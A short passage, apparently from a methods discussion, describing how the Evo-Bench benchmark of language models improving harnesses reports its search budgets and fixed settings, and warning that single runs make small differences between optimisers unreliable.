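*Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models improve harnesses, reports much of this information about its searches. Its main experiments allow the optimiser 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours, and use the same seed, agent model and grading model throughout. It also reports that each experiment ran only once. A small difference between two optimisers could therefore come from one lucky search.
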